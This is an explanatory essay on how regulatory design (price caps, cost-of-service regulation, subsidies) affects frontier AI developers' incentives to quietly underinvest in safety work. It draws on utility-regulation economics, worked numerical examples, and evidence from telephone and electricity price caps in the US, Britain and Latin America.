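# How regulatory design affects hidden underinvestment in AI safety work

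## Safety spending that outsiders cannot see, and two ways of regulating a firm

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They put part of their money, staff time and computing power into safety work: alignment research (the study of how to make a model pursue the aims its developer intends), model evaluation, safeguards, monitoring and information security. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this work a developer does, or how well it does it. A developer can end an evaluation a week early, leave a security post empty or move computing power from a safety team to a product team, and the model it releases will look the same to customers. A quiet cut is a reduction in safety work that outsiders cannot readily see.

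Regulators of electricity, gas, water, telephones and railways have long faced a similar problem with maintenance and service quality. A gas network that delays replacing an old pipe can usually still deliver gas a year later. These regulators control what a company may charge in two basic ways, cost-of-service regulation and price caps, which differ in who gains when the company spends less. The question of who gains also applies to AI laws, pledges and subsidies.

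### What safety work consists of, and what it leaves to see

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists safety work in detail. Developers that sign it commit to evaluating their models with methods such as question sets, simulated attacks by testers (red-teaming) and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. They also commit to open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. The listed safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse certain requests. Signatories also name the attackers they mean to withstand, including insiders, and protect the model accordingly. They continue to monitor the model after release.

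The public can see some of this. Anyone can check whether a released model refuses a dangerous request. Independent evaluators with access to a model can publish their findings, and a signatory may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The EU's AI Office sees more than the public because it receives a Model Report, which gives the evaluation results, explains how the developer ran and scored the tests, includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describes the internal evaluation teams' access and resources.

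Much of the rest stays inside the company. Skipping a test produces no bad result for outsiders to see, and they cannot tell a poorly defended model from a well defended one until someone steals it. Even in the Model Report, the developer describes its own resources. Signatories must also ensure "adequate resources" for managing risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the developer is the first to judge what is adequate. It may have little reason to volunteer more. AI companies' economic incentives hinder transparency, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's international scientific review of AI risks.

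### Who sets the price, and who keeps a saving

Under cost-of-service regulation, the regulator sets a firm's revenue to cover its approved costs plus a return on its capital. In the United States, state commissions do this for privately owned electricity distributors in a formal hearing called a rate case. The company presents its costs, and the commission decides which are reasonable and sets prices based on the total. If the company later cuts its network's running costs by $10 million a year, the next rate case lowers its revenue by about that amount, and customers get the saving. Customers also pay more when approved costs rise.

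Under a price cap, the regulator fixes prices or revenue for some years and lets the firm keep what it saves. A firm that cuts its yearly costs by $10 million keeps the $10 million each year until the plan ends. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) describes how these plans usually work. The regulator starts with prices below those that cost-of-service regulation would give, so that customers receive part of the expected savings at once. Prices then typically rise each year by the rate of inflation minus an expected gain in productivity. With inflation at 3% and an expected gain of 1%, they rise by 2%. Plans in the electricity sector often last four or five years. During that time, the firm's own costs mostly don't affect what it may charge, although many plans let the regulator reopen the terms after a large shock that the firm neither caused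 nor foresaw.

One formula covers both regimes:

R = a + bC

Here R is the revenue the firm may collect, C is its cost, and a is a fixed amount that does not depend on what the firm spends. The number b is the pass-through share: the part of each extra dollar of cost that someone other than the firm pays. Pure cost-of-service regulation has b = 1, and a is then the return on capital, which the formula treats as a fixed sum for simplicity. A pure price cap has b = 0, so revenue equals a whatever the firm spends. Subtracting cost from revenue gives the firm's profit:

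R − C = a − (1 − b)C

Each dollar saved therefore adds 1 − b dollars to profit. The share 1 − b is the incentive power of the regime, a standard idea in the economics of regulation. Tirole's Nobel Prize lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy* (2014), defines the "power of the incentive scheme" in the same way but uses b for the share that the firm bears, so b = 1 there means a fixed price.

Traditional regulation largely insured utilities against their own poor cost performance, and Tirole blames it for inflated costs and dissatisfied customers. Price caps, which have high incentive power, correct this, but they let a firm profit from good luck as well as from effort.

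### Regimes between the two poles

Actual regimes mix cost-of-service regulation with price caps. The economist Paul Joskow, in a review of how American regulators treat electricity networks, calls the choice between the two a "false dichotomy". Cost-of-service regulation works partly like a price cap because rate cases come at irregular intervals. Prices stay fixed between them, and the company keeps whatever it saves until the next one. Economists call this delay regulatory lag, and it can be long. In earlier work, Joskow found that about a third of the utilities he examined had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972. Price caps, in turn, depend on cost-of-service methods, because every three to five years the regulator uses the company's costs to set new starting prices. When Massachusetts regulators revised the incentive plan for Boston's electricity distributor in 2022, they devoted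 about 450 of the order's 550 pages to traditional cost-of-service calculations.

Other regulators deliberately choose a middle value of b. The *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, sets the rules for gas networks and electricity transmission from April 2026 to March 2031. Ofgem gives each company a spending allowance and splits any overspend or underspend between the company and its customers. The gas transmission company keeps 39% of an underspend, and gas distribution companies keep 50%, as the consultancy Oxera (2025) notes. If A is the allowance and r the permitted return, the 39% rule gives R = r + 0.39A + 0.61C, which is the general formula with b = 0.61.

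The table below shows this for an imaginary company that has an allowance of $100 million and a permitted return of $5 million but spends only $90 million. The cost-of-service row assumes that the regulator adjusts prices immediately.

| Regime | Pass-through share (b) | Revenue at a cost of $100m | Revenue at a cost of $90m | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cost-of-service | 1 | $105m | $95m | $0 |
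| British gas transmission rule | 0.61 | $105m | $98.9m | $3.9m |
| British gas distribution rule | 0.5 | $105m | $100m | $5m |
| Pure price cap | 0 | $105m | $105m | $10m |

Within one company, b can also vary by type of spending. Ofgem lets companies pass on in full any costs entirely outside their control, so b = 1 for those costs. For some projects, it ties funding to delivery and can take the money back for customers if the company does not do the work. A company can still gain by completing such a project cheaply, but should not gain by skipping it. This separates thrift from neglect only where the regulator can tell whether the company has done the work.

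### Quality that a regulator cannot check

The formula includes only cost, so a dollar saved by skipping an inspection adds as much to profit as a dollar saved through better purchasing. Tirole therefore warns that making a firm accountable for its costs also gives it an incentive to skimp on quality, and that strong incentives require closer monitoring of quality. Brown and Sappington likewise advise regulators to write explicit quality standards into incentive plans, with financial penalties for falling short.

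That advice works for things a regulator can count, such as the length of power cuts, but not for unverifiable quality, which an outside party cannot measure well enough to reward or punish. Price caps have had this problem from the start. Joskow recounts that Stephen Littlechild, who proposed a cap for British Telecom in 1983, saw that it could encourage the company to reduce service quality but thought it too difficult to identify every aspect of quality that mattered. Littlechild suggested a general clause in the company's licence committing it to maintain quality. The EU code's call for adequate resources is a similar clause and leaves a similar amount to the company's discretion.

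A regulator cannot always judge quality from sales. Buyers discover the quality of some products, which economists call experience goods, only by using them. According to *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries* (2020), a theoretical study of a regulated monopoly, current sales of such a good carry no information about its quality, so the regulator has only the cost-reimbursement rule to promote both quality and thrift. Reimbursing a larger share of costs weakens the firm's incentives to cut quality and to cut waste by the same amount. The US Department of Defense has often accepted this trade-off by using cost-plus contracts, which repay a supplier's costs and add a fee, on the ground that quality was important and hard to specify in advance. This example comes from *Three Factors Limiting the Power of Incentives*, a passage posted online without a named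 author, so it shows that the argument is familiar but not how well such contracts performed.

### What carries over to AI developers

No regulator sets the price of AI models, so a frontier developer is under neither a price cap nor cost-of-service regulation. The concept of incentive power still carries over to AI. No study appears to have applied the evidence on price caps directly to AI oversight, and the steps below are inferences from the economics of utilities.

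A law might impose a fixed duty on a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities and publish a summary. The developer's income does not rise when it spends more on parts of the testing that nobody measures, so b = 0 for those parts. If it cuts $1 million from them, it keeps $1 million, as a firm under a price cap would. A developer with no legal duty is in much the same position, because a firm in a competitive market cannot raise its prices merely because its own costs went up. Competition normally protects quality because customers leave a supplier whose product gets worse, but they can hardly leave over a decline they cannot see, and some of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it.

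Other policies raise b. A tax credit worth 20% of safety research spending would give b = 0.2, and a government that repaid half the cost of testing would give b = 0.5. A cost-plus contract for safety work would give b = 1 for the work it covered. All of these resemble cost-of-service regulation in raising b, and they share its weakness. A developer that bears little of the cost has little reason to spend the money well or to be strict about what it labels as safety.

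The analogy is imperfect. When a price cap expires, the regulator can pass the utility's savings on to customers at the next review. Nothing comparable takes savings on safety work away from an AI developer, which suggests that the temptation to underspend lasts longer than it does for a utility. Direct spending is also only part of the cost of safety work. Suppose an evaluation takes a month, costs $2 million in wages and computing, and delays a product that would have earned $20 million in that month, none of which the developer can recover later. A government that repaid the whole $2 million (b = 1) would cover only 2/22, or about 9%, of the developer's total cost. Reimbursement is therefore likely to work better for tasks that do not delay a release.

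A developer facing high incentive power does not necessarily cut safety spending. An accident or a theft could cost it far more than it saved, and its managers may care about safety for its own sake. Brown and Sappington consider a company that always works diligently for its customers' welfare. A regulator could let such a company choose its own methods and quality levels and then repay its costs, but they add that this case seldom occurs in practice. How AI companies have treated their safety teams is a separate empirical question.

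### When a smaller budget is not a shortfall

A developer's safety budget can fall because the developer has become more efficient. If it automates a set of tests, for example, it might run the same tests for half the money. Utility regulators expect such gains. Ofgem sets allowances on the assumption that even efficient networks will become 1% more productive every year, so a network that does the same work for 1% less has met the target without underinvesting.

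Hidden underinvestment means doing less safety work than would be best for society, where outsiders cannot see the shortfall. The best level here follows Brown and Sappington's definition of efficient service quality as the level at which benefits exceed costs by the widest margin. It does not depend on past spending, so a developer can underinvest without cutting its safety budget. Signatories of the EU code may phase in their security measures as their models become more capable, which implies that more capable models need more protection. If a security team's budget stays level for three years while the models it guards become much more valuable to thieves, the team may fall further behind each year.

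A regulator cannot tell from budget figures alone why a developer's safety spending is low. The model may have needed little work, the staff may have worked efficiently, or they may have left something out. Tirole describes two things that a regulated firm knows and its regulator does not: how favourable its circumstances are, and how much effort it makes. To distinguish the three explanations, the regulator would have to know how much work the model required and what work the money bought, and the developer is better informed about both.

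## How a firm decides what to cut when quality is not measured

A firm usually knows whether it is saving money by working more efficiently or by lowering quality, and it chooses between the two according to how much each earns. Economists have studied that choice since the 1970s, mostly in telephone companies, railways and building contractors. In most of their models, strong incentives to reduce costs also encourage a firm to cut quality that nobody rewards. Some of the exceptions are directly relevant to AI developers.

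### Little reward for quality under a fixed price

*Monopoly, Quality and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) traces the difficulty to the information missing from prices. A regulator who wants the right level of quality needs to know how much customers value it on average. Market prices don't provide this, because they reflect only the wishes of the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy.

Once a regulator fixes the price, a firm cannot charge more for an improvement and gains only through extra sales. Suppose a telephone company may charge $50 a month for a line that costs it $45. An improvement would cost $1 million a month and be worth $3 a month to each of its million existing customers, or $3 million in total. If the improvement attracted 20,000 new customers, the company would earn an extra $100,000 a month from them but lose $900,000 overall, so it would not make the improvement.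 Spence showed that a monopoly under price regulation supplies less quality than would be best for society, according to *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, which analyzes how new competitors change this result.

In *Price Regulation and Quality*, Weisman (2002) showed in a formal model that lowering a price cap generally reduces a firm's investment in quality, because a smaller margin between price and cost means less profit from each extra customer. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole had made the same point in words two years earlier. In a survey of regulatory theory, Armstrong and Sappington write that a firm under a price cap bears the full cost of improving quality but cannot recover the full value of the improvement to consumers.

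Spence suggested that regulating a firm's rate of return, a form of cost-of-service regulation, might have advantages where quality varies. Armstrong and Sappington link these possible advantages to quality that requires a lot of capital. A firm that earns a return on every approved asset has a reason to build spare capacity, and sometimes too much of it. This bias is known as the Averch–Johnson effect.

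### Effort goes to the task that pays

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its running example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Tests capture basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking. Because the teacher's time is limited, an hour spent on curiosity now means giving up the extra pay that an hour of test preparation would bring.

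An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the task, the employer can only do the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk, because any bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to the deadline.

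This result assumes that the builder will do some work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people get some pleasure from work up to a limit, and that within that limit they will divide their time as the employer asks. If a worker did nothing unless paid for it, weak incentives would produce neither speed nor care. For an AI company, the equivalent assumption is that managers and researchers want safety work done well and will do it if nothing pulls them away.

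The same logic covers maintenance. An accountant can count this year's output but can't easily measure how a machine's condition has changed, so strong rewards for output lead workers to neglect the machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence that employers understand this. A franchisee, who owns the long-term value of a restaurant, kept at least 90% of its sales. The managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus based on sales or profit. This pattern fits the model, although other differences between franchisees and employees could also contribute.

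Another remedy is to split the tasks between people. In the model, one worker should get the easily measured tasks and strong rewards, while another gets the remaining tasks and weak rewards. For AI developers, this suggests having separate safety staff whose pay does not depend on release dates. This helps those staff concentrate on safety, but the executives who divide money and computing power between the teams still face the firm's own incentives.

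Laffont and Tirole applied similar reasoning to regulated firms, with cost savings as the measured task and quality as the unmeasured one. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, summarise the result as showing that stronger incentives lower both costs and quality. This needs qualifying for goods whose quality buyers can judge before they buy, because sales then respond to quality and the regulator can reward sales directly. For these goods, Laffont and Tirole's *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries* finds that a strong concern for quality may favour either a fixed price or cost reimbursement, depending on whether quality and quantity are substitutes or complements.

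### Cuts that the contract does not forbid

Hart and colleagues reached a related conclusion from the limits of contracts. In their model, a government hires a private company to run a prison. The contract describes a basic service but cannot cover in advance every change the manager might make. The company may make any cost cut the contract does not forbid. To improve quality, it has to ask the government for more money, and the two split the gain equally.

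Suppose hiring cheaper guards would save the company $100,000, reduce the value of the service to the public by $60,000 and take $50,000 worth of the manager's effort. The company would go ahead because it would gain $50,000, even though society would lose $10,000. Hart and colleagues prove that a private owner in this position puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality.

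In the model, private provision is always cheaper than public provision, but its quality may be higher or lower. A government employee needs permission to cut costs or make improvements and keeps even less of the gain than a private firm does, so public management produces too little of both. Private quality is more likely to be higher where cost cuts do little damage and improvements matter a lot.

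Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. An AI law with a fixed testing duty, for example, leaves the developer to decide whatever the law does not mention, such as how long testers spend on a model after the required tests. The encouraging half of the model probably applies less well, because usually no government will pay a developer afterwards for a safety improvement it did not request.

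### Quality from investment and quality from effort

Strong incentives do not harm every kind of quality. *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility* (Ovaere, 2017) reports that, in a 2002 paper by Yukihiro Kidokoro, a price cap lowers quality that comes from investment but raises quality that comes from effort. On a railway, extra tracks and carriages are investment, while better organisation of the trains already running is closer to effort. A manager who keeps the savings has a reason to organise the work better, which may also benefit passengers.

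In a simulation of crowded commuter lines in Kidokoro's *Regulatory Reform and the Congestion of Urban Railways*, moving from rate-of-return regulation to a price cap made the railway companies more efficient but substantially reduced their capacity and lowered social welfare. A companion paper, *Rate-of-return and Price-cap Regulations for Congested Urban Railways*, shows that a price cap can correct crowding if it depends on either measured congestion or how much the company invests. The congestion-based cap does this without weakening the company's effort to cut costs, while the investment-based cap distorts that effort.

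The comparison favours paying for results over paying for inputs, provided that someone can measure the results. The safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than congestion, so a regulator may have to pay for inputs instead and accept some waste. Kidokoro's distinction between investment and effort also suggests that the most exposed safety work is the kind that resembles investment, such as secure hardware, testing infrastructure and computing power set aside for alignment research. Running an incident team better resembles effort, and a developer that keeps its savings might well do it.

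### A worked example

The following example shows how the pass-through share b changes a firm's choices. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the numbers are invented.

A firm spends x on safety and bears (1 − b)x of the cost. Safety work saves the firm 4√x in losses of its own, such as lost customers and lawsuits. Society as a whole, including the firm, gains 12√x. The square root means that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm maximises

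4√x − (1 − b)x

and keeps spending until the last dollar brings in as much as it costs the firm. That happens when 2/√x = 1 − b, which gives

x = 4/(1 − b)²

With no reimbursement (b = 0), the firm spends 4 on safety work. It spends 16 at b = 0.5 and 36 at b = 2/3. The best level for society, which maximises 12√x − x, is also 36, so the firm with no reimbursement spends only a ninth of the ideal amount.

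The firm receives one third of the benefit of safety work (4 out of 12), so it chooses correctly when it also bears one third of the cost. Ovaere derives a similar rule for utilities whose quality the regulator can measure, which is that rewards for quality and for cost savings should be equally strong. Most of the real cases that Ovaere collected break this rule. Companies kept about half of any cost saving but received the full estimated value of improvements in measured quality, so the model predicts that they will provide too much measured quality. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, such rewards could also draw companies' attention away from quality that nobody measures.

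But higher pass-through weakens the firm's incentive to save money elsewhere. Suppose the same b applies to the firm's ordinary costs. The firm can reduce those costs by e through effort that costs it e²/20, and it keeps only (1 − b)e of the saving, so its best choice is e = 10(1 − b). The table shows the results for society, leaving out the reimbursement because it only moves money from one party to another.

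| Pass-through share (b) | Safety spending (x) | Net benefit of safety (12√x − x) | Ordinary costs saved (e) | Net benefit of saving (e − e²/20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 5 | 3.75 | 35.75 |
| 2/3 | 36 | 36 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 38.8 |

Raising b from 0 to 2/3 adds 16 in safety benefits and loses about 2.2 in efficiency. The best single share is about 0.66, slightly below two thirds. If a government raised the money through taxes, the harm done by those taxes would lower the best share further.

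The best single share depends heavily on the size of the rest of the business. If the firm could find ten times as many ordinary savings (e = 100(1 − b), at an effort cost of e²/200), the best single share would drop to about 0.23, and the firm would spend only about 6.7 on safety. Reimbursing a large company for the same share of all its costs is therefore a poor choice when its safety budget is small, because the waste elsewhere would soon outweigh the gain in safety.

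### When ordinary costs pass as safety

The obvious solution is to reimburse two thirds of safety spending and none of the firm's ordinary costs. In the original example, the firm would then spend 36 on safety and still save 10 on ordinary costs. The total benefit would be 41, which is higher than in any row of the table.

This works only if the payer can tell safety costs from ordinary ones. If the firm can label ordinary costs as safety, it gets 67 cents for each dollar it relabels. If all its costs qualified, it would keep only a third of each dollar it saved on ordinary costs, and the total would fall back to 38.8. The payer would also pay much more.

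A ceiling on the reimbursement limits the government's bill but can make the outcome worse. Suppose the government covers two thirds of reported safety spending, up to a limit of 36 in reported spending. A firm with enough ordinary costs can relabel 32 worth of them as safety spending and reach the limit without any new safety work. Another dollar of real safety spending then brings no extra reimbursement, so the firm spends 4, as it would at b = 0. It reports 36 and collects 24, and society gets a total of 25, the same as with no programme.

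Utility regulators know this problem as cost shifting. Armstrong and Sappington describe firms that sell both regulated and unregulated services and charge customers of the regulated services for the costs of the unregulated ones. Such a firm may also choose technologies with high shared costs if the regulator assigns most of those costs to the regulated side. AI developers have many shared costs. The same computing cluster can run safety evaluations and train products, and research on making a model follow instructions serves both safety and product development.

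Accurate accounts would not entirely remove the problem. Ovaere describes how electricity transmission companies in Sweden had incentives to reduce operating costs but earned a regulated return on capital, which gave them a reason to buy equipment to save on operations. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, responded to a similar distortion by putting both kinds of cost under one cap from 2015. An AI developer reimbursed for two thirds of its safety computing costs but none of its safety staff costs would likewise have a reason to run more automated tests and hire fewer people to interpret them.

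### Harm that comes late, seldom or on too large a scale

The firm's gain of 4√x represents future losses that it expects to avoid. If those losses are ten years away and the firm discounts future money at 7% a year, they count for about half as much today. The gain becomes 2√x, so the firm's unreimbursed spending falls from 4 to 1.

If society discounts the future at the same rate as the firm, its ideal spending would fall from 36 to 9, and the firm would still provide a ninth of the ideal. Delay deepens the relative shortfall only if the firm discounts the future more heavily than society does. That is plausible where managers expect to change jobs before the harm arrives, or where a company needs to raise money within a year and an unfinished safety programme would not show up in its results.

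When accidents are rare, outsiders also learn little from a firm's safety record. Suppose good safety work keeps the chance of a serious accident at 1% a year, and a hidden cut doubles it to 2%. Over five years, the careful firm has a 95% chance of no accident and the careless firm has a 90% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. The careless firm has saved money every year, and customers, insurers and even its directors may conclude that the cut did no harm.

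A third problem arises when the possible harm exceeds what the firm could pay. Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court cannot take more than the firm owns. In Shavell's (2005) model, people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause engage in the risky activity too often and take too little care. The model concerns individuals, but Shavell expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

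Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, since it can lose no more than it has. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Raising the legal penalty would not help, because the developer could not pay the existing one in full. Weisman finds a similar limit in utility regulation, where raising the penalty rate gives a firm no further reason to invest in quality once the penalty reaches a legal ceiling.

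A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so meeting the standard removes the whole risk of losing its assets. But a court has to decide what proper care was and whether the firm took it, and a hidden cut is hard to prove afterwards. In the worked example, limited assets would reduce the firm's gain from safety below 4√x. If they halved that gain, the firm would receive only a sixth of the benefit, and the right pass-through share would rise from 2/3 to 5/6.

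### Four differences between utilities and AI developers

Most of these models describe one firm under a regulator or a contract, with a known standard of quality and fairly stable costs. AI developers differ in four ways that could weaken the comparison.

AI developers compete and set their own prices, so a developer could charge more for a safer model. Hart and colleagues point out that private firms face exactly the right incentives under ideal competition, because cutting quality lowers the price customers will pay. Ma and Mak (2015) describe a health care model that differs from the standard one only in how patients learn about quality. In this model, fixed payments and cost reimbursement can produce identical quality and cost incentives.

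These results, however, require customers who can judge quality or learn about it later. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) reviews economic literature in which reputation protects hidden quality when buyers know what firms did in the past and prices leave enough profit to make a good reputation worth keeping. Quiet cuts make it harder for buyers to know what firms did, and a price war would reduce the profit. *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* finds that when several firms compete under price regulation, they may supply too much quality or too little, depending on how each expects its rivals to react. Competition therefore makes the direction of the error less certain for quality that customers notice.

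Weisman shows that a regulated telephone company invests more in quality if poor service would also reduce its sales in a competitive market, such as long-distance calls. A frontier developer that sells cloud services or office software might similarly want to protect its reputation, which would give it more reason to avoid visible failures than to do work whose absence nobody would notice.

Electricity regulators can put a price on failure. Ovaere reports that Britain valued each megawatt-hour of undelivered electricity at £16,000 and set the main transmission company a target of 316 undelivered megawatt-hours a year. Nobody can state a comparable price or target for dangerous behaviour by an AI model. The curve 12√x is therefore the least realistic part of the worked example.

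This objection affects the size of the remedy more than the direction of the problem. A firm that bears all the cost of safety work and receives only part of the benefit will do too little, whatever the exact curve. To choose b, a regulator must estimate that part, and the estimate could be badly wrong. In Ovaere's model, greater uncertainty about costs and about the value of quality calls for weaker incentives on both. In one illustration, the best incentive power for each is 0.5. But the model assumes that the regulator knows roughly how wide the uncertainty is, which may not be true for AI.

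Power cuts happen every year, so a regulator can compare one company's record with another's. The worst AI failures may never have happened. If so, experience with frequent utility failures is a weak guide to how developers treat the gravest risks, and this objection has no complete answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument still applies, because it becomes stronger as measurement becomes harder. If nobody can measure a task at all, any strong reward for a competing task draws effort away from it.

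**Fast-changing costs.** A utility's costs usually change slowly enough for a regulator to set an allowance for several years. Even so, *Price-cap regulation* (Cowan, 2002) lists the time between price reviews among the main design choices. In AI, a method that cost a developer a million dollars one year may cost far less the next, so a fixed allowance for safety work could soon be much too high or too low.

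A percentage works better than a fixed sum when the price of safety work changes. Suppose the price halves in the worked example. Society's ideal amount of work rises fourfold, and ideal spending doubles from 36 to 72. With b still at two thirds, the firm chooses 72 without any new decision by the government, while a fixed budget of 36 would buy only half the ideal amount. The doubling depends on the square-root curve. If the benefits of safety work ran out sooner, the ideal budget would shrink as the work became cheaper, and a firm facing the right percentage would rightly cut its spending.

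## Evidence from price caps: telephones, electricity, water, rail and nuclear power

A firm under a price cap is expected to protect the quality that affects its income and cut spending on the rest. Researchers can test fairly well whether firms protect the quality that affects their income, because telephone and electricity companies report faults and power cuts. It is harder to test whether firms cut back elsewhere, because there is no data on quality that nobody measures. Most of what economists know about these cuts comes from individual companies, often after a failure.

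Service quality under price caps is also hard to compare precisely with quality under cost-of-service regulation. California's utility regulator, the CPUC, acknowledges that it rarely measured service quality systematically during its first 60 years of setting rates, and it issued its first general order on telephone service quality only in 1973. By the CPUC's account, cost-of-service regulation encouraged quality improvements that required equipment, while those that required more staff brought a company "only risk and no reward" until the next rate case.

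### American telephone companies

*The State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation* (Abel, 2000) reports that more than three quarters of US state commissions had chosen price caps for their main telephone companies by 2000. Most did so in the mid-1990s. Other commissions kept traditional regulation, so researchers could compare states.

*Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) compares telephone service under traditional regulation from 1991 to 2002 with service under price regulation and under earnings sharing, in which a company and its customers split profits above a set level. Under the two newer regimes, companies installed lines faster, received fewer fault reports and had more satisfied customers, but they kept fewer of their installation appointments and took longer to fix reported faults.

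The measures that got worse were no harder to observe than the ones that improved. The *Technical Appendix* by Ai, Martinez and Sappington charts the share of appointments kept and the time taken to fix faults alongside the other measures, and customers know whether a technician came. The results therefore don't fit the idea that companies cut only what nobody can see.

A difference between equipment and staff may explain more. Ai and Sappington (2002), in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, found that companies modernised their networks more under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation between 1986 and 1999. Newer equipment should break down less often, but each repair still takes a technician's time. This would explain fewer faults and slower repairs, but not faster installation, which also needs technicians. This explanation also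 conflicts with Kidokoro's railway model, in which a price cap harms the quality that comes from investment.

The changes were modest. The appendix gives simpler estimates that don't account for why each state chose its regime. They imply that, at the average level of local competition, price regulation shortened a household's wait for a new line by about 0.8 of a working day and lengthened a repair by about two hours. Companies kept almost 99% of their appointments with households on average, so a dramatic decline could hardly have gone unnoticed. In the same estimates, local competition was associated with faster household repairs under rate-of-return regulation, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared under price regulation.

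The main weakness is that states chose their own regimes. A commission might have adopted price caps because service was already poor or its companies were already modernising. Ai and colleagues tried to remove this bias by predicting each state's regime from facts such as the governor's party, the size of the commission's staff and the state's population density. They concede that these predictors are imperfect. Population density, for example, could affect repair times directly, because technicians in rural states drive further.

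Uri (2003), in *Service Quality and the Impact of Incentive Regulation in Telecommunications*, reached a more negative conclusion about access services, the connections that local companies sold mainly to long-distance carriers. Uri combined measures such as installation time, appointments kept, faults and repair time, and found that overall quality fell between 1991 and 2000. Federal price caps covered the large local companies throughout that decade, so the decline could reflect the caps or anything else that changed in those years, such as the growth of internet traffic. Uri proposed lowering the price cap of any company whose service was unacceptable. Sappington (2003), in *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality*, reviewed the American studies then available and also found that some aspects of quality improved and others deteriorated.

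### Power cuts with and without penalties

The most direct test of penalties comes from American electricity distributors. In *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution*, Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) studied 78 utilities in 23 states from 1993 to 1999. During that period, some of them moved from rate-of-return regulation to price caps or similar plans, only some of which set quality standards. According to Brown and Sappington's summary, power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, except where the plan included explicit financial penalties for poor service.

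Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, in *Incentives to Quality and Investment*, report that Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka linked higher maintenance spending to shorter power cuts, and found weak evidence that quality standards led utilities to spend more on maintenance, as the theory predicts.

But a commission that writes penalties into its plan may also supervise its utilities more closely in other ways, so some of the measured effect of penalties could come from that supervision. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka recorded only whether a plan had quality standards, so their results don't show how large a penalty needs to be. Seven years is also short compared with the life of a power line. A utility could keep its power cuts brief with good repair crews while its poles and cables aged unnoticed.

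Brown and Sappington cite research by Domah and Pollitt (2001) that found rising service quality in Britain's electricity distribution between 1985 and 1998. During that period, the government privatised the distributors and put them under price caps. The regulator did not introduce its main scheme of payments for fewer and shorter power cuts until April 2002, so quality can improve under a cap without such a scheme. But privatisation, new technology and the cap all arrived within a few years of each other, and the finding does not show how much each contributed.

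*Incentive regulation, productivity growth and environmental effects* (Ajayi, Anaya and Pollitt, 2021) examined the later scheme using data on all 14 British distribution areas from 1990–91 to 2018–19. It measured productivity as how much electricity companies delivered, how many customers they served and how much network they ran for a given amount of spending. Productivity grew by 0.8% a year on this measure, and by 1.8% a year when companies were also credited for reducing the minutes customers spent without power. Brown and Sappington cite the 2022 version of this research as evidence that quality improved when plans included explicit rewards for it.

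More than three quarters of the difference between the two growth rates comes from 2015–16, the first year of a new price control. Productivity fell by 2.1% that year without the credit for quality but rose by 21.9% with it. Ajayi and colleagues valued the reduction in lost minutes at the regulator's payment rate, so a higher rate might have produced part of the jump even if service had hardly changed. There is also no comparison group, because every British distributor faced the scheme. The study is therefore better evidence that quality improvements can be valuable than that the payments caused them.

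### Quality rules in Latin America

A larger study, *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023), covers 143 electricity distributors in nine countries from 2003 to 2019. After countries adopted their most important quality rule, usually one with fines or compensation for customers, the average time without power fell from 40.8 to 24.1 hours per customer a year, or by about 40%. The number of power cuts fell by 45%. The study compares having a quality rule with not having one, regardless of how prices were set.

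These averages conceal large differences between countries:

| Country | Year of rule | Hours without power, before | Hours without power, after | Change in hours | Power cuts, before | Power cuts, after | Change in power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 2018 | 104.4 | 14.1 | −86% | 82.5 | 9.3 | −89% |
| Colombia | 2008 | 130.0 | 32.9 | −75% | 83.7 | 33.6 | −60% |
| El Salvador | 2014 | 21.0 | 8.4 | −60% | 9.9 | 3.5 | −65% |
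| Dominican Republic | 2012 | 128.5 | 115.7 | −10% | 40.0 | 26.8 | −33% |
| Brazil | 2009 | 17.6 | 16.8 | −5% | 16.2 | 12.0 | −26% |
| Costa Rica | 2015 | 9.7 | 10.0 | +3% | 11.1 | 7.8 | −30% |
| Panama | 2013 | 22.8 | 43.6 | +91% | 10.3 | 18.5 | +80% |
| Chile | 2019 | 3.6 | no data | unknown | 9.1 | no data | unknown |
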